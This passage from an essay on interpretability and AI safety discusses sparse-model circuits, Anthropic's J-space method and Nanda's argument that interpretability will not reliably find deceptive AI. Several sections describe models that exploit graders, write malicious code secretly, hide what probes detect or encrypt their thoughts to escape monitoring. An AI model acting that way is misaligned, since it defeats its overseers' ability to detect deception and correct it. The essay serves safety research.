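Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the activity of an "open bracket" detector over all the text so far and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15, it would work like this:

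| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then got the model to make them. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The successful predictions are good evidence for the debugger analogy, because the researchers used the explanation to work out where to look for failures. Without the circuit, someone might still have found the long-list failure by testing lists of different lengths, but would have had less reason to try a stray bracket in a comment.

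The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models, and had trouble getting beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, so there may be room for progress.

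The circuits are also less complete than they look. The researchers chose three that seemed simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some parts the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217. An explanation of what a component does in one task may leave out most of what it does elsewhere.

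*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) begins to address this by trying to explain single weights instead of whole tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The tests used Gao's coding model, a pair of models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with about 70 million parameters. The paper makes progress towards more complete explanations without extending them to larger models.

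Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect, and the models had only four layers each. The researchers suggest building a sparse counterpart for one important part of a leading model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would need far less computing power, but it would provide only partial understanding.

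### The concepts a model can put into words

Anthropic's research on the J-space took the opposite approach and looked for one informative part of a large model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) gives the details of the method, which the researchers used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the effect of a very small change in one layer's activations over 1,000 prompts:

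J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the activations at that layer, and h_final is the activations at the last layer, which determine the model's words. E is the average over prompts and positions in the text.

Averaging across unrelated texts helps filter out effects that are specific to one text. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the score of the word "fraud" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three unrelated texts. The average is 0.3, so the direction probably represents fraud in a form that the model can generally put into words. If the changes were 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, the average would be zero, because the push raised the score in only one text and lowered it in the other two.

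Researchers can use J to turn any activation at that layer into a ranked list of words. When Claude had to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it could still talk normally, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but lost more complex abilities such as multi-step reasoning.

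Nanda discusses one such case in the commentary he wrote alongside Dehaene and colleagues. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out "France" before "Paris". Researchers can change the answer by replacing "France" in the J-space with another country. In the middle layers, this worked better than replacing "Paris", which suggests that the model worked out the country first and was not just representing something generally French. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two replacements worked about equally well on some prompts. He was still convinced that models have a working memory of this kind, though he thought the J-space only approximated it.

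The method has had some use in safety experiments. In a model that had learned to exploit its graders, the lists contained "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code they contained "secretly" and "trick". During some alignment tests the lists contained "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations caused harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

Nanda was very impressed that the method revealed the grader-exploiting model's aim, which had taken human researchers a lot of work to find, but he thought malicious training was easy to detect anyway. He was also wary of the experiment that removed "fake" and "fictional", because removing them may stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. When Anthropic gave the method to an automated auditor, the method did somewhat better than an SAE and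 about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at explaining reward hacking and unexpected changes of language.

Nanda expected the method to be good at suggesting explanations but less good at confirming them. He also expected it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He wanted to try it on Gemini. There is no known case of the method changing a decision to release a model.

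The training method based on the J-space improved Claude's behaviour using an explanation that covers only a small part of the model. Researchers taught Claude to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the related concepts from its J-space.

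### The case for partial understanding

If the J-space results hold up, they suggest one way that partial understanding could be enough for safety. A small, fairly readable part of the model would carry out most of its deliberate reasoning, and many messy rules of thumb would handle everything else. A complicated plan to deceive people would have to pass through the readable part, where an auditor could notice it.

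The argument is weakest in assuming that danger requires deliberate reasoning. Claude could continue a Spanish passage without relying on its J-space, and a harmful habit that training had made automatic might not depend on it either. The model that wrote malicious code did show signs in its J-space, but one example doesn't mean that others would.

Nanda argued for partial understanding without relying on finding such a part, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a May 2025 post prompted by Amodei's essay. He was answering an argument he used to believe, that a deceptive AI can easily fake its words but not its thoughts, so interpretability is the way to get highly reliable safeguards. Nanda agreed that behaviour can mislead, but he thought people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. He doubted that any current approach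 would make superintelligence reliably safe, which he suggested could mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

He therefore recommended combining many imperfect methods. Developers could read a model's reasoning, edit it so that the model acts as if it is not being tested, ask many copies the same question and compare their answers, and set traps for misbehaviour. Interpretability would add evidence with different weaknesses. Nanda called it one layer of defence, not the thing that "will save us". He expected this to be most useful for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which could be dangerous but should be much easier to control than a superintelligence.

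In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader compared such safeguards to the extra pieces a chess player has when a much stronger opponent starts without a queen. With a large enough advantage, the weaker player should win. Others mentioned that a chess program trained to play without its queen reportedly performs at an Elo rating between 2000 and 2700, from strong amateur to leading grandmaster, and that a superintelligence might not keep to the rules. Enough safeguards could in principle contain a more intelligent system, but nobody knows how many it would take.

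### Can anyone show that a model isn't deceptive?

The ambitious programme is attractive mainly because it might show that a model contains no deception. Nanda thought this would be extremely hard, and asked whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to be sure they had missed nothing.

The answer depends on where deception is likely to be. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a deceptive mechanism, and auditors will recognise it if it is in the part of the model they understand. If they find nothing, this is the chance that the mechanism is there after all:

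| Share of the model understood | If it could equally be anywhere | If half of such mechanisms are always in the part nobody understands |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5.3% |

In the middle column, 90 per cent understanding is already very useful, but in the last column, even going from 90 to 99 per cent hardly helps. The last column could be the realistic one, because training against the deception a tool detects would tend to leave the deception it misses. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They expect it may widen as models grow, and warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding could fail unexpectedly.

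Even the part of a model that researchers understand may depend on parts they don't. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image model in which one neuron detects curves and passes the result to a neuron in a later layer. Researchers can study the connection and conclude that a curve will activate the later neuron, but to guarantee this they would also have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal.

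One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Gao's group does this on a tiny scale when it runs a circuit with everything else fixed at its average. But another participant replied that explanations so far had accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Another worry was that the understood part would be a very long list of rules, each sensible on its own, which might combine in ways nobody foresaw.

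A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised the possibility that researchers could find a good explanation of a model for each of many small datasets and still have no explanation that covers all of them. If so, success on 20 separate tasks, or even 20,000, would not justify a claim about the whole model.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a different route to what it calls "full, algorithmic understanding". Researchers can estimate how often a model does something by running it on random inputs, but this works badly for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. The centre hopes to find algorithms that use a network's structure to make such estimates at least as well as sampling does. These algorithms could use details of the network that no person could keep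 in mind. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model.

Some people think it is unnecessary to prove that deception is absent. One reader argued that a nearly aligned model will either help people align its successors or pretend to, so people only need to know whether deception is low and falling or high and rising. That is much easier than checking every part of a model. However, measured deception would also fall if models got better at hiding it, much as Claude commented less often on being tested while it got better at recognising tests.

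An auditing game could provide better evidence. One team would hide deceptive mechanisms in the parts of some models that interpreters understand least, and leave other models unmodified. If a second team reliably certified the clean models and never certified a deceptive one, claims that a model has no deceptive mechanisms would be much more credible. Repeatedly finding the mechanisms in the small unexplained remainder would favour Nanda's view. Auditing games so far have mostly tested whether investigators can find a flaw they know is there.

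### Is most of the benefit in the last few per cent?

A commenter on Segerie's 2023 essay argued that mechanistic interpretability that builds up from neurons and circuits probably has to achieve very ambitious goals before it is useful at all. The commenter thought methods that start from high-level concepts had a clearer path to being useful. To find out whether a model is deceptive by working up from its parts, someone would first have to explain nearly all of them, and until then simpler methods would do better.

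By the commenter's standard, researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90 per cent of what training had put into it. An AI built from their explanation should work about as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of the training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, the commenter estimated that the explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. A person reading 100 pages a day would need about five and a half years to read it.

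By a similar measure, OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 kept the equivalent of only about 10 per cent. Gao also concedes that neurons and connections picked at random from his sparse models are usually much harder to interpret than those in his published circuits. If the commenter is right, the field is still far from the point where its work becomes useful.

Some partial explanations have already been useful, but they don't settle whether the commenter is right. The commenter exempted high-level methods, which include Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 and Google's probes. The best counterexample is the partial circuit Anthropic traced to explain why Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation, though another Claude model could guess the cause without it. It would be strong evidence against the commenter's view if a partial circuit revealed a dangerous flaw that probes, prompts and careful reading had all missed.

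A model trained against a probe may learn to hide what the probe detects. One reader of Gao's post argued that this familiar problem limits partial methods in general, whereas full understanding might let developers correct the cause and could be harder to evade. Another reader feared that an advanced AI could encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing for a partial method to read.

This part of the argument should be testable on small models. Researchers could train some models to evade a probe and others to evade a detailed circuit-based explanation, and compare how much training each takes. If the probe and the explanation failed equally quickly, ambitious interpretability work would lose one of its main advantages.

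Another reader doubted that full understanding was a coherent goal. They argued that a person can't keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader saw no reason to call the goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only to give more reliable answers than other methods. They added that even approximate explanations have problems in practice, because some model components work against the main computation and others take over when researchers remove something. The reader still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, so the disagreement has a limited effect on which research to fund.

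### How much time is there?

Gao thinks researchers could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. In their paper, he, Rajaram and colleagues aim for models as capable as GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Even if this plan succeeds, it will produce well-understood models years behind the ones people worry about. Its value for safety would come from finding mechanisms that also exist in leading models, or from better methods for studying them.

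One defender of ambitious work said a direction should count as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI, and thought it plausible that researchers have more than a few years. A ten-year programme would be too late if dangerous systems are five years away. Google DeepMind's team puts more weight on short timelines, which is one of its main reasons for preferring methods that can be tested now.

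Automation could change that. If the programme would take ten years at today's pace, but AI systems made the work five times as fast after three years, the remaining work would take 1.4 years and the programme would finish in 4.4. But the same systems would probably also speed up the development of more capable AI, so the deadline might come sooner. Nanda said he couldn't reason well about what thousands of years' worth of automated interpretability research would achieve. He thought it could arrive before superintelligence and might allow work that isn't feasible today, such as inspecting every feature of an SAE in detail.

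If researchers produce an interpretable GPT-1 within the next year or two, that would be a good reason to take the ambitious timetable more seriously, especially if AI agents did most of the interpreting and their explanations passed causal scrubbing. If sparse models still have no more than tens of millions of nonzero weights by then, it will be hard to argue that full understanding of a leading model is close enough to base plans on.

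### Will the knowledge carry over to dangerous models?

Gao wants deep understanding partly because he expects future AI to be very different. Google DeepMind's team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will be fairly similar to current language models, so it makes sense to study the newest models and adapt as they change. The team adds that much existing interpretability work has not carried over to new kinds of model, and that it is hard to predict what will.

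There is some evidence that findings carry over between current models. The failure on long lists appeared in both sparse and ordinary transformers, and the main J-space results appeared in both Claude and Qwen. But all of these are transformers that produce text one token at a time, so this is weak evidence about systems with a different design.

A model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words would be a harder test for both sides. Developers could no longer read its reasoning, so they would lose what Nanda considers one of the most useful safeguards at present. He thinks methods for reading a model's working memory would then be even more valuable. But he warns that the J-space method might stop working, because it translates activations into words, and long training in this kind of reasoning could produce activations that words can't express. Gao's circuits don't depend on words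 in the same way, but nobody has found one in such a model.

Researchers could start to find out by training a small model to reason in numbers and giving it a hidden aim that they know about. They could then test whether the J-space method, ordinary probes or a sparse version of the model reveals the aim, and whether any of these still works after much more training.
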